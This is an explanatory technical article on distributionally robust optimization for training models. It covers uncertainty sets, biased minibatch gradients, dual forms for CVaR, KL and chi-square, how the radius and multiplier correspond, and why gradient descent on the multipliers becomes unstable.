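# Training models on distributionally robust objectives: Lagrange multipliers, primal–dual algorithms and their tuning

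## What a worst-case training objective is and why ordinary gradient descent cannot use it directly

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a way to fit a model, or make any decision from data, without knowing exactly which probability distribution future data will follow. It looks for the model whose worst expected loss across a set of plausible distributions is lowest. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. In machine learning, DRO is mostly appealing because models with good average accuracy keep failing on particular kinds of input.

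Ordinary training minimizes an average. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss on training example $i$, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. With $N$ examples the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta),$$

and its name is empirical risk minimization (ERM). Every example has the same weight, $1/N$, so a kind of example that makes up one percent of the data has one percent of the say.

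A network can have high average accuracy and still do badly on rare classes. Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroPlast*, trained a network on 10,015 photographs of skin lesions covering seven diagnoses, and it reached an accuracy of about 81%. Harmless moles make up 67% of the photographs, so a program that always answered "mole" would have scored 67%. The network recognized 95.6% of the moles but only 45.2% of the melanomas and 15.7% of the dermatofibromas, a benign growth with just 115 photographs in the set. It did badly on the rare classes even though it was trained with a focal loss, which shifts weight from easy examples to hard ones. Plain ERM produces the same pattern. On celebrity photographs, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured 94.8% average accuracy and 41.1% on the worst of four groups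 defined by hair color and gender.

An average of this kind holds only for the mixture of cases that produced it. *ProME* (2026), a method for training without group labels, starts from the problem that the proportions of the groups may change once a model is in use, even if each group looks the same as before. If all seven skin diagnoses were equally common, the network's accuracy would be 59%, even though no diagnosis had become harder. Networks often do worse on some groups because they rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label for most examples but not all. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures, backgrounds and clinical heuristics as examples.

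DRO replaces the average with a worst case:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big].$$

Here $z$ is a data point, $\mathcal{U}$ is the uncertainty set (operations researchers say "ambiguity set"), and "sup" means the largest value that any distribution $Q$ in the set can produce. Researchers often call the maximizing side of the problem the adversary. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the empirical distribution of the training data, the formula is ERM again. If it contains every distribution over every possible input, the objective becomes the largest loss on any possible input. This is classical robust optimization, which, as Kuhn and colleagues note, can be far too conservative to be useful. The useful sets lie between these extremes, so the choice of set matters.

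### Four kinds of uncertainty set

An *f-divergence ball* keeps the training examples and changes only their weights. The adversary picks weights $q_1,\dots,q_N$ that are non-negative and sum to one. An f-divergence measures how far these weights are from uniform, and the radius $\rho$ limits that distance. The two most common divergences in practice are chi-square, which averages the squared deviations of $Nq_i$ from 1, and Kullback–Leibler (KL), which is $\sum_i q_i\log(Nq_i)$. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) puts a factor of one half in front of chi-square and Kuhn and colleagues do not, so a radius of 0.5 in the first convention is a radius of 1 in the second.

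*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data. Its uncertainty set contains all weightings in which no example gets more than $1/(\alpha N)$, which is $1/\alpha$ times its ordinary share.

Four training examples are enough to show the difference. Suppose their current losses are 1, 2, 3 and 10.

| Loss of the example | Weight in ERM | Weight in CVaR, $\alpha = 1/2$ | Weight in a chi-square ball, $\rho = 0.5$ (with the factor one half) |
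|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| **Resulting loss** | **4** | **6.5** | **7.54** |

CVaR gives equal weight to all examples above a loss cutoff and none to those below it. The chi-square ball shifts weight toward examples in proportion to their loss, so the worst example here gets two thirds of the total. The CVaR weights also lie at a chi-square distance of exactly 0.5, so the two columns can be compared fairly. If the example with loss 10 is a mislabeled photograph, both objectives will put extra weight on fitting the wrong label, and the chi-square objective will put more on it than CVaR.

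KL and chi-square balls contain only reweighted versions of the training data, so if the training set has no photograph from a certain camera, no radius will add one. A *Wasserstein ball* also contains distributions made by moving the data. Kuhn and colleagues compare two distributions to piles of sand, where the distance between them is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, and the work of moving each grain depends on where it starts and ends. The radius limits the total work. Within that limit, an adversary can change every photograph a little or a few photographs a lot, and the results need not match anything in the training set. This is why Wasserstein DRO is closely related to adversarial training, in which a model learns from deliberately perturbed inputs.

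The last kind of set contains *mixtures of groups*. Somebody divides the training data into predefined groups, and $\mathcal{U}$ consists of every distribution that mixes them in some proportion. The worst mixture always includes the worst group, and nothing is gained by blending in a better one, so the maximum puts all its weight on a single group:

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big],$$

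where $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$. This is group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues preferred it to a divergence ball because a broad ball can admit implausible distributions, and a model that guards against them becomes needlessly pessimistic. The price is knowledge. Somebody must say in advance which groups matter and label every training example accordingly, and in the setting of *ProME* those labels are missing from the training data.

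### Why a small batch gives the wrong gradient

*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) identifies the inner worst-case expectation, the "sup", as the central challenge. For neural networks, the difficulty comes from how training computes gradients.

The gradient of a loss is the direction in parameter space along which it rises fastest, and gradient descent steps the opposite way. For ERM, the exact gradient is the average of all $N$ per-example gradients, so computing it requires running the model over the whole dataset before every step. Stochastic gradient descent instead uses the average gradient of a small random batch, perhaps 128 examples. Each batch gives a somewhat wrong direction, but the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over all possible batches is exactly the full gradient. Its errors therefore largely cancel over many steps, whereas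 a biased estimate has a systematic error that does not cancel, and following it leads to the minimum of some other function.

ERM takes little computation because its stochastic gradients are unbiased. Levy and colleagues note that, for convex losses (discussed below), stochastic gradient descent gets within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable loss after on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ gradient computations, regardless of the number of examples or parameters.

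Now take the reweighting form of DRO, $\max_q \sum_i q_i\ell_i(\theta)$. At first sight its gradient looks forbidding, because the worst-case weights themselves change whenever $\theta$ does. Danskin's rule removes that worry. If $q^*$ denotes the worst-case weights at the current $\theta$, and they are unique, then

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{q\in\mathcal{U}} \sum_i q_i\,\ell_i(\theta) \;=\; \sum_i q^*_i\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta).$$

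The gradient of the maximum is the ordinary weighted gradient with the weights held fixed at their worst-case values $q^*$. Roughly, this is because $q^*$ already maximizes the weighted loss, so the small shift in $q^*$ when the parameters change has no first-order effect on the maximum. Where several weightings tie for worst, the maximum can have a kink, but for convex losses any of the tied weightings still gives a subgradient, which can be used in place of the gradient.

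A correct algorithm computes all $N$ losses at each step, finds $q^*$, and updates the model with the weighted gradient. Finding $q^*$ is easy; for the CVaR set it amounts to sorting the losses. But these full passes over the data bring the total to order $N/\epsilon^2$ gradient computations. With a million training examples, that is a million times as many as ERM needs, ignoring constants.

The obvious economy is to do the same thing on a batch: draw a few examples, find the worst-case weights among them, and use those. This fails, and the four examples above show how. Keep CVaR at $\alpha=1/2$ and draw batches of two different examples. Each batch puts all its weight on the larger of its two losses. There are six possible batches, and the example with loss 10 comes out on top in three of them, the example with loss 3 in two, and the example with loss 2 in one. Averaged over the six batches,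 the weights are therefore

- 0.50 on the loss of 10, where the correct weight is 0.50;
- 0.33 on the loss of 3, where the correct weight is 0.50;
- 0.17 on the loss of 2, where the correct weight is zero.

On average, an example outside the worst half of the data supplies a sixth of the gradient. Drawing more batches of two does not correct this, because the gradient estimate is biased. Larger batches reduce the bias, and Levy and colleagues worked out how fast it shrinks.

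This happens because $q^*_i$ depends on the losses of all the examples, and a batch contains only some of them. For example, whether a loss of 2 is in the worst half depends on all the other losses. ERM doesn't have this problem because its weights are $1/N$ whatever the losses are.

Groups cause a similar problem. In the celebrity data used by Sagawa and colleagues, the smallest group is blond men, who appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. A batch of 128 photographs drawn uniformly contains about one of them on average, and about a third of such batches contain none and so give no information about whether blond men are currently the worst group.

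Ordinary gradient descent lacks only the worst-case weights $q^*$. If we knew them before each step, we could sample examples with those probabilities and average their gradients to get an unbiased estimate of the objective's gradient with the usual amount of computation. DRO algorithms differ mainly in how they obtain these weights or avoid needing them.

### Prices, saddle points and convexity

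The main tool for removing a constraint is the *Lagrange multiplier*, which replaces the constraint with a penalty. The adversary can move any distance, but the objective it maximizes loses $\lambda$ for each unit of divergence. If $\lambda$ is too low, the adversary goes beyond the radius $\rho$, and if it is too high, the adversary stays well inside. At the right value of $\lambda$, the adversary stops exactly at $\rho$, so the constraint is no longer needed.

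The *radius multiplier* $\lambda$ also measures how much the constraint matters. In the chi-square column of the table, the right value of $\lambda$ is about 3.54, so widening the radius from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the worst-case loss by about 0.035. A second multiplier, $\eta$, makes the weights sum to one and behaves like a loss threshold. For CVaR in the same example, $\eta$ can take any value between 2 and 3, and only examples with losses above it get weight.

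If we treat the adversary's weights $q$ as variables, we can view DRO as a two-player game in which one player chooses $\theta$ to lower the weighted loss and the other chooses $q$ to raise it. A *saddle point* is a pair $(\theta^*, q^*)$ at which neither player can do better by changing only their own variable. When a saddle point exists, minimizing over $\theta$ against the worst $q$ gives the same value as maximizing over $q$ against the best $\theta$, so it doesn't matter which player moves first.

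Saddle points need not exist, but convexity helps guarantee them. A loss is convex in the parameters if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Linear and logistic regression have convex losses, but neural networks do not. Taking the worst case over non-negative weights preserves convexity, so if every $\ell_i$ is convex, the DRO objective is also convex and all its local minima are global. A saddle point then exists under the mild conditions that the parameter range and the set of weights are closed, bounded and convex.

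A worst-case objective may have no saddle point if the model has only two possible settings. Suppose one setting gives losses of 0 and 1 on two examples, and the other gives 1 and 0. If the adversary chooses the example weights after the model's setting is fixed, the loss is 1 for either setting. If the adversary must choose the weights first, its best choice is to weight the examples equally, and the loss is 0.5. No saddle point exists because these two values differ. If the model can move continuously between the two settings, with the losses changing linearly, both values become 0.5.

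Most of the theory behind these methods assumes convex losses, but the losses of neural networks are non-convex. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues, 2025) lists this gap among the main obstacles to using DRO in deep learning. For a network, the usual guarantee is only that the algorithm approaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, and the model at that point may not be good.

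### Three routes around the inner maximum

One route is to *minimize over the multipliers*. For the divergence sets and CVaR, the worst case over $N$ weights equals a minimum over one or two multipliers, called the dual form. Training then minimizes over $\theta$, $\lambda$ and $\eta$ together. The rewritten objective is again an average over examples, with no weights that depend on the whole dataset, so a small batch gives an unbiased gradient. That gradient may still be badly behaved, especially when $\lambda$ is one of the variables.

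One can also *fix the multiplier*, setting $\lambda$ by hand and dropping the radius constraint. This Lagrangian relaxation gives the penalized form of DRO, which is easier to optimize than the constrained form, but the trainer can no longer set the radius directly. The radius now depends on $\lambda$ and on the spread of the losses, so it changes as the model trains.

The remaining option is a primal–dual method, which stores the adversary's weights $q$ and updates them alongside the model, taking a small step for $\theta$ and then a small step for $q$. The weights lag behind the true worst case, which can be useful. Feoktistov and colleagues point out that a high loss early in training may only mean that the model has not learned much yet, and that jumping straight to the worst-case weights overreacts to this noise. Storing and updating the weights is easy with a handful of groups, but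 not with one weight per training example. Levy and colleagues put the worst-case complexity of existing stochastic primal–dual methods for CVaR at order $N/\epsilon^2$, no better than using the full passes over the data that these methods were meant to avoid. The model and the weights also need separate step sizes, $s_\theta$ and $s_q$, and a poor pairing can prevent them from converging.

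## Up to 2013: rewriting the worst case as a minimization over multipliers

Researchers in finance and operations research had worked out the dual forms for CVaR and the divergence sets by 2013, mostly for portfolio and inventory problems. *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2000) treated CVaR, *Kullback-Leibler divergence constrained distributionally robust optimization* (Hu and Hong, 2012) treated KL balls, and *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues, 2011 working paper, published in *Management Science* in 2013) covered f-divergences in general. The same derivation gives all of these dual forms.

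Four training examples with losses 0, 1, 2 and 5 are enough to check every step. Their mean is 2, and their variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 3.5.

### From N weights to two numbers

Let $r_i = Nq_i$ be the factor by which the adversary multiplies the ordinary weight of example $i$, so ERM has $r_i=1$ for every example. Let $\mathbb{E}$ be the unweighted average over the training data. An f-divergence is $D(r)=\mathbb{E}[f(r)]$, where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. The chi-square divergence with a factor of one half has $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$, and KL has $f(t)=t\log t-t+1$.

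For a fixed model, the worst case is

$$\max_{r\ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}[r\ell]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[r]=1,\quad \mathbb{E}[f(r)]\le\rho .$$

Attach the normalization multiplier $\eta$ to the constraint that the weights average one, and the radius multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ to the radius. This gives the Lagrangian

$$\mathbb{E}[r\ell]-\eta\,(\mathbb{E}[r]-1)-\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[f(r)]-\rho)\;=\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(\ell-\eta)-\lambda f(r)\big]+\lambda\rho+\eta .$$

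For weights that satisfy both constraints, the $\eta$ term is zero and the $\lambda$ term is non-negative, so the Lagrangian is at least as large as the weighted loss. Its maximum over *all* non-negative $r$ is therefore an upper bound on the worst case for any $\eta$ and $\lambda$, a property called weak duality.

That maximum is easy to compute. With the constraints gone, nothing ties one example's weight to another's, so the problem splits into $N$ separate ones, each over a single number $t\ge0$:

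$$\max_{t\ge0}\big\{t(\ell_i-\eta)-\lambda f(t)\big\}=\lambda f^*\!\Big(\frac{\ell_i-\eta}{\lambda}\Big),\qquad f^*(s)=\sup_{t\ge0}\{st-f(t)\}.$$

The function $f^*$ is the *Fenchel conjugate* of $f$, so $f^*(s)$ is the maximum of $st-f(t)$ over weights $t$. Here $s$ is the adversary's gain per unit of weight, and $f(t)$ is its penalty for using weight $t$. The slope of $f^*$ at $s$ is the maximizing $t$, so the worst-case weights are $r_i=(f^*)'\big((\ell_i-\eta)/\lambda\big)$.

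The last step is to pick the multipliers that make the bound as tight as possible:

$$\sup_{Q:\,D\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\inf_{\lambda\ge0,\;\eta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda f^*\Big(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]+\lambda\rho+\eta .$$

This is the dual form, and training minimizes the right-hand side over $\theta$ as well. The right-hand side is an average over examples, so small batches give unbiased gradients. But plain gradient descent on this formula fails because $\lambda$ is in a denominator, as work from 2016 onward showed.

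Ben-Tal and colleagues show that if every loss is convex in the parameters, the dual is jointly convex in the parameters and multipliers. They use the fact that, for each fixed $t$, the quantity $t(\ell-\eta)-\lambda f(t)$ is linear in $\ell$, $\eta$ and $\lambda$, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. A single minimization then replaces the min–max problem.

The formula has barely changed since. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) uses it in the form above, and *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) restates it as a lemma for training language models, though the printed lemma omits the average over the data.

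### When the bound is exact

The derivation so far proves only that the right-hand side is at least as large as the worst case. *Strong duality* means that the two sides are equal. With finitely many examples, it holds whenever $\rho>0$. Ben-Tal and colleagues point out that the uniform weights then have divergence zero, which puts them strictly inside the ball, and a convex problem with such a strictly feasible point has no duality gap.

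Alexander Shapiro extended the result in 2017 to data distributions that are not finite lists. In their survey of the current theory, Kuhn and colleagues prove it under three conditions: the average loss is not minus infinity, $\rho$ is positive, and $f$ is continuous at 1. Their proof uses the concavity of $V(\rho)$, the worst-case loss at radius $\rho$. $V$ is concave because if one weighting is feasible at radius $\rho_1$ and another at $\rho_2$, their average is feasible at the average radius. At every point inside its domain, a concave function equals the lowest of its tangent lines. Minimizing over $\lambda$ means searching through those lines, with $\lambda$ as the slope.

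At $\rho=0$ the ball contains only the training distribution, and there may be no finite $\lambda$ that attains the minimum. In the four-loss example with chi-square, the right-hand side for $\lambda\geq2$ is $2+1.75/\lambda$, which approaches the mean of 2 as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches it.

For some divergences, the ball includes distributions that put weight on inputs the training data lack. KL and chi-square exclude them because $f$ grows faster than linearly, which makes the divergence of any such distribution infinite. With total variation, which measures half the average of $|r-1|$, $f$ grows only linearly, so the adversary can move some weight to the worst possible input, seen or unseen. Kuhn and colleagues show that the dual then has an extra condition involving the largest loss on any possible input. Ben-Tal and colleagues avoid this condition by allowing only reweightings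 of the data points, as does much of the DRO literature.

### CVaR: a threshold and the excess above it

The CVaR set allows any weights with $r_i\le1/\alpha$. In the language of f-divergences, $f$ is zero between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and infinite beyond. Its conjugate is $f^*(s)=\max(s,0)/\alpha$, and when this goes into the dual, $\lambda$ cancels inside the average. The remaining term $\lambda\rho$ is smallest as $\lambda$ goes to zero, which leaves

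$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_\eta\;\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(x)_+$ means $\max(x,0)$.

For the four losses at $\alpha=0.5$, the worst half is 2 and 5, with average 3.5. The formula gives the same value at every threshold $\eta$ from 1 to 2. At $\eta=2$, only the loss of 5 exceeds the threshold, by 3, and the value is $2+2\cdot\tfrac34=3.5$. At $\eta=1$, the excesses are 1 and 4, and the value is $1+2\cdot\tfrac54=3.5$. Outside this range the value is higher. For example, $\eta=0$ and $\eta=3$ both give 4.

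The minimizing $\eta$ is the *value at risk*, the loss level that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of cases exceed, which banks had long used by itself to measure risk. Rockafellar and Uryasev's new contribution was a single minimization that returns both the value at risk and the optimal CVaR. For portfolios with many instruments, the calculation often becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve at large scale. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to distributions with jumps, including the finite samples used in machine learning.

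### KL: the logarithm of an average of exponentials

For KL, the conjugate is $f^*(s)=e^s-1$. With $\lambda$ fixed, setting the derivative with respect to $\eta$ to zero gives $\eta=\lambda\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$. Substituting this back removes $\eta$ altogether:

$$\sup_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]+\lambda\rho\Big\},\qquad r_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\ell/\lambda}]} .$$

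Without $\lambda\rho$, the objective is the penalized form. At $\lambda=2$ the four exponentials are 1, 1.65, 2.72 and 12.18, and their average is 4.39, so the penalized form equals $2\log 4.39 = 2.96$. Dividing each exponential by the average gives the worst-case weights 0.23, 0.38, 0.62 and 2.78. Exponentials are never zero, so even the example with zero loss keeps some weight.

Eliminating $\eta$ leaves the logarithm outside the average, so the objective is no longer an average over examples, and the gradient from a small batch is biased again.

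Hu and Hong also showed that the best $\lambda$ is zero when the radius is large enough for the adversary to put all its weight on the highest loss. If a fraction $\kappa$ of the data has that loss, the radius must be at least $\log(1/\kappa)$. In the example, $\kappa=1/4$, so the robust loss is 5 at any KL radius of $\log4\approx1.39$ or more. For a dataset of a million examples with a single worst one, the radius must be at least about 13.8.

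They also found that the worst-case loss over a KL ball is finite only if $\mathbb{E}[e^{s\ell}]$ is finite for some positive $s$, which means that very large losses must be exponentially rare. If the losses have heavier tails than this, the worst case is infinite however small the radius. The robust loss computed on a finite training set is still finite, because the set's largest loss is finite, but it grows without limit as more data arrive. The same happens with total variation and any other distance that is small whenever the KL divergence is small. Chi-square is less sensitive, because its worst case is finite as long as the losses have finite variance.

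### Chi-square: weights that rise in a straight line

With $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$ the conjugate is $f^*(s)=\tfrac12(s+1)_+^2-\tfrac12$, and the worst-case weights are

$$r_i=\Big(1+\frac{\ell_i-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)_+ .$$

Each weight increases linearly with the loss wherever the weight is positive. If all the weights are positive, $\eta$ must equal the mean loss, because the weights must average one.

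When $\lambda=2$ in the example, $\eta=2$ and the weights on the losses 0, 1, 2 and 5 are 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5. The weighted loss is $(0.5+2+12.5)/4=3.75$. The divergence is half the average of $(r-1)^2$, or 0.4375, and multiplying it by $\lambda$ gives a penalty of 0.875. The penalized value is $3.75-0.875=2.875$.

In the constrained form, $\lambda$ also has a closed-form minimum. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* shifts $\eta$ by a multiple of $\lambda$ so that the conjugate simplifies. For chi-square, minimizing over $\lambda$ then leaves a single threshold:

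$$\sup_{Q:\,D\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\sqrt{1+2\rho}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]}\Big\}.$$

This closely resembles the CVaR formula, with the root-mean-square excess in place of the average excess. At $\rho=0.4375$ the best shifted threshold is $\eta=0$ and the average squared loss is 7.5, so the formula gives $\sqrt{1.875\times7.5}=3.75$. The square root outside the average biases small-batch gradients, as the logarithm does for KL.

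### How the radius and the multiplier correspond

The weighted loss of 3.75 in the penalized calculation and the constrained value of 3.75 are the same number for a reason. Write $P(\lambda)=\max_r\{\mathbb{E}[r\ell]-\lambda D(r)\}$ for the penalized form, with $r$ still averaging one. Minimizing the dual over $\eta$ alone gives $P(\lambda)+\lambda\rho$, so

$$V(\rho)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\{P(\lambda)+\lambda\rho\}.$$

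The constrained form is the penalized form plus a charge for the radius, at the most favorable price. For the four losses and chi-square:

| $\lambda$ | Weights on losses 0, 1, 2, 5 | Divergence of those weights | Weighted loss | $P(\lambda)$ | $P(\lambda)+0.4375\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0.5, 3.5 | 1.0625 | 4.625 | 3.5625 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0, 0.5, 1, 2.5 | 0.4375 | 3.75 | 2.875 | **3.75** |
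| 4 | 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.75 | 0.109 | 2.875 | 2.4375 | 4.19 |

The last column is smallest at $\lambda=2$, where the adversary's weights have a divergence of exactly 0.4375. Fixing $\lambda=2$ therefore gives the same weights as fixing $\rho=0.4375$.

The correspondence between radius and multiplier ends at a radius of 1.5, which is what the adversary needs to put all the weight on the loss of 5. It does so at any multiplier of 0.75 or less, so all those multipliers match the same radius. For larger radii, the best multiplier is zero. Levy and colleagues write a single dual for objectives that combine a radius limit with a penalty, and the constrained and penalized forms are special cases of it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration* (2022) uses the correspondence to design an algorithm that reduces the constrained problem to a penalized one.

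The match holds only for the current losses, and training changes them. Suppose every loss in the example halves, to 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5. At $\lambda=2$ the weights become 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.75, as in the row for $\lambda=4$, and the radius drops from 0.4375 to 0.109. To keep the original radius, the trainer would have to halve $\lambda$ to 1. If the losses doubled instead, the weights at $\lambda=2$ would be those in the row for $\lambda=1$, and the radius would be 1.06.

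This holds for every f-divergence, because the worst-case weights depend on the losses only through $(\ell_i-\eta)/\lambda$. With chi-square and no weights at zero, the implied radius is $\mathrm{Var}(\ell)/(2\lambda^2)$, where $\mathrm{Var}(\ell)$ is the variance of the losses. If all losses shrink by a factor of ten during training, a fixed $\lambda$ gives a radius one hundredth as large. Training with a fixed $\lambda$ therefore starts with a strong adversary, when the losses are large and spread out, and ends close to ERM. A fixed radius keeps the adversary's strength constant, but the optimizer has to keep adjusting $\lambda$ as the model changes.

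### Why a small radius acts as a variance penalty

For chi-square, the worst case has a simple form when the radius is small. Write $r_i=1+\delta_i$, where the $\delta_i$ average zero. The adversary's gain over the ordinary mean $\bar\ell$ is $\mathbb{E}[\delta(\ell-\bar\ell)]$, and the radius limits $\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]$ to $2\rho$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain is at most $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the losses, and the adversary reaches this maximum by making $\delta_i$ proportional to $\ell_i-\bar\ell$. Hence

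$$V(\rho)=\bar\ell+\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)} .$$

In the example, this is $2+\sqrt{0.875\times3.5}=3.75$, which matches the other two calculations. The corresponding formula for the penalized form is $P(\lambda)=\bar\ell+\mathrm{Var}(\ell)/(2\lambda)$, which gives $2+3.5/4=2.875$. Minimizing the robust loss therefore means lowering the average and the spread of the losses together. Kuhn and colleagues credit John Duchi and Hongseok Namkoong with showing how closely chi-square DRO and variance regularization are related.

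The formula is exact only while all the weights are non-negative. In the example, the weight on the zero loss reaches zero at $\rho=0.4375$. Beyond that point, the formula overstates the worst case. At $\rho=1.0625$ it gives 4.73 instead of the true 4.625, and at $\rho=1.5$ it gives 5.24, which is more than the largest loss.

Penalizing the standard deviation directly can reward a model for getting worse. If the smallest loss rises from 0 to 0.5 at $\rho=1.0625$ and the others stay the same, the mean-plus-deviation formula falls from 4.73 to 4.67, even though the model now does worse on an easy example. The robust loss stays at 4.625 because that example has zero weight. DRO's weights are non-negative, so a higher loss on any example can never lower its objective. Non-negative weights also preserve convexity, which a penalty on the standard deviation can destroy.

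Other smooth divergences behave the same way at small radii, because any such $f$ is close to a parabola near $t=1$. KL has the same curvature there as chi-square with the factor one half. For the four losses, the KL and chi-square penalized values are 2.182 and 2.175 at $\lambda=10$, and 2.96 and 2.875 at $\lambda=2$, where the weights are far from uniform. CVaR has no such expansion, because its $f$ is flat around 1.

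The variance formula also suggests how large the radius should be, at least when the aim is to guard against sampling error. Suppose the data fall into $m$ possible outcomes, and $N$ observations give estimates of their probabilities. Ben-Tal and colleagues choose the radius so that the ball contains the true probabilities with, say, 95% confidence:

$$\rho=\frac{f''(1)}{2N}\,\chi^2_{m-1,\,0.95},$$

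where $\chi^2_{m-1,\,0.95}$ is the 95th percentile of the chi-square distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom and $f''(1)$ is the curvature of $f$ at 1. If 100 observations fall evenly into four outcomes with losses 0, 1, 2 and 5, the percentile is 7.81, the radius is 0.039, and the worst-case loss is 2.52. The usual one-sided 95% upper bound on a mean would be about 2.31. The ball gives a higher figure because it covers the whole vector of probabilities, while the usual bound covers only the mean. For a bound on the mean alone, Kuhn and colleagues report that a radius shrinking in proportion to $1/N$ is again the right rate, and that for likelihood sets, which reverse the roles of the two distributions in KL, it gives the least conservative bound as the data grow.

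Hu and Hong connect the KL radius to a different probability, the chance that a single random outcome satisfies a constraint. Requiring the constraint to hold on average under every distribution in a KL ball of radius $\rho$ is equivalent to a well-known conservative substitute for requiring it to hold with probability at least $1-e^{-\rho}$. A probability of 95% corresponds to a radius of 3.0, more than seventy times the 0.039 above. The 95% in Ben-Tal and colleagues' calculation instead allows for error in the estimated probabilities. With four equally likely losses, a KL radius of 3.0 exceeds $\log4$, so the robust loss would be the maximum.

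Neither recipe transfers directly to training a network. The confidence formula assumes a fixed number of outcomes, each observed many times, but in a typical training set every example is its own outcome, observed once. Setting $m=N$ gives a radius of 0.54 for a thousand examples and 0.50 for a million. The radius does not shrink toward zero, and at a chi-square radius of one half the variance formula adds one standard deviation to the mean loss, however much data there is.

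## 2016 to 2018: gradient descent on the multipliers fails, and two ways around it

Namkoong and Duchi (2016), in *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences*, report that running stochastic gradient descent on the model parameters $\theta$ and the multipliers $\lambda$ and $\eta$ together generally fails, even though the dual form is an average over examples and is jointly convex in all three for convex losses. It fails because the variance of the objective and of its gradients explodes as $\lambda$ goes to zero. They also tried keeping $\lambda$ above a positive bound that shrinks during training, but this failed too.

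The paper leaves these simulations out "because they are a bit boring". A reviewer for NIPS 2016, where it was published, had asked for a dataset on which descent fails, but the published version has none. The algebra does show the source of the problem.

### What happens when λ gets small

Take chi-square with the factor one half, and shift the threshold $\eta$ by $\lambda$, as in the closed form of the previous section. The dual is then

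$$J(\theta,\lambda,\eta)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]}{2\lambda}+\lambda\Big(\rho+\tfrac12\Big)+\eta .$$

An example with loss above the threshold contributes $(\ell-\eta)^2/(2\lambda)$, and the derivative of this term with respect to $\lambda$ is

$$-\frac{(\ell-\eta)^2}{2\lambda^2}.$$

If $\lambda$ falls by a factor of ten, the derivative grows a hundredfold and its variance across examples ten-thousandfold.

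Suppose training has reduced the four losses of the earlier example to a tenth of their size, so they are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. At a radius of 0.4375 the best values are $\lambda=0.2$ and $\eta=0$. Suppose gradient descent starts from these values, with a step size of 0.1 and one random example per step. If the first two draws are both the zero loss, each lowers $\lambda$ by about 0.094, leaving it at 0.0125. If the next draw is the loss of 0.5, the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is about $-799$, and the step raises $\lambda$ to about 80, four hundred times its best value. Each later step can lower $\lambda$ by only about 0.09. Meanwhile the examples' weights, $(\ell-\eta)_+/\lambda$, average 0.0025 instead of 1, so the model barely changes for hundreds of steps.

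This can happen even when the objective is jointly convex. The function $x^2/\lambda$ is convex in $x$ and $\lambda$ together, but it becomes arbitrarily steep near $\lambda=0$, and the guarantees for stochastic gradient descent require a bound on the average squared gradient. Keeping $\lambda$ above a fixed positive threshold provides that bound, but it rules out solutions whose best $\lambda$ is below the threshold. Lowering the threshold toward zero makes the gradients noisy again.

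It is hard to judge how often the iterates in the 2016 simulations entered this region. Namkoong and Duchi were interested in very small radii, for which the best $\lambda$ is large. With 2,000 examples and a radius of 0.00135, roughly the values in one of their experiments, the variance formula gives a best $\lambda$ of 19 standard deviations of the loss. At such a radius, small values of $\lambda$ are a problem only if the iterates reach them on the way to the optimum.

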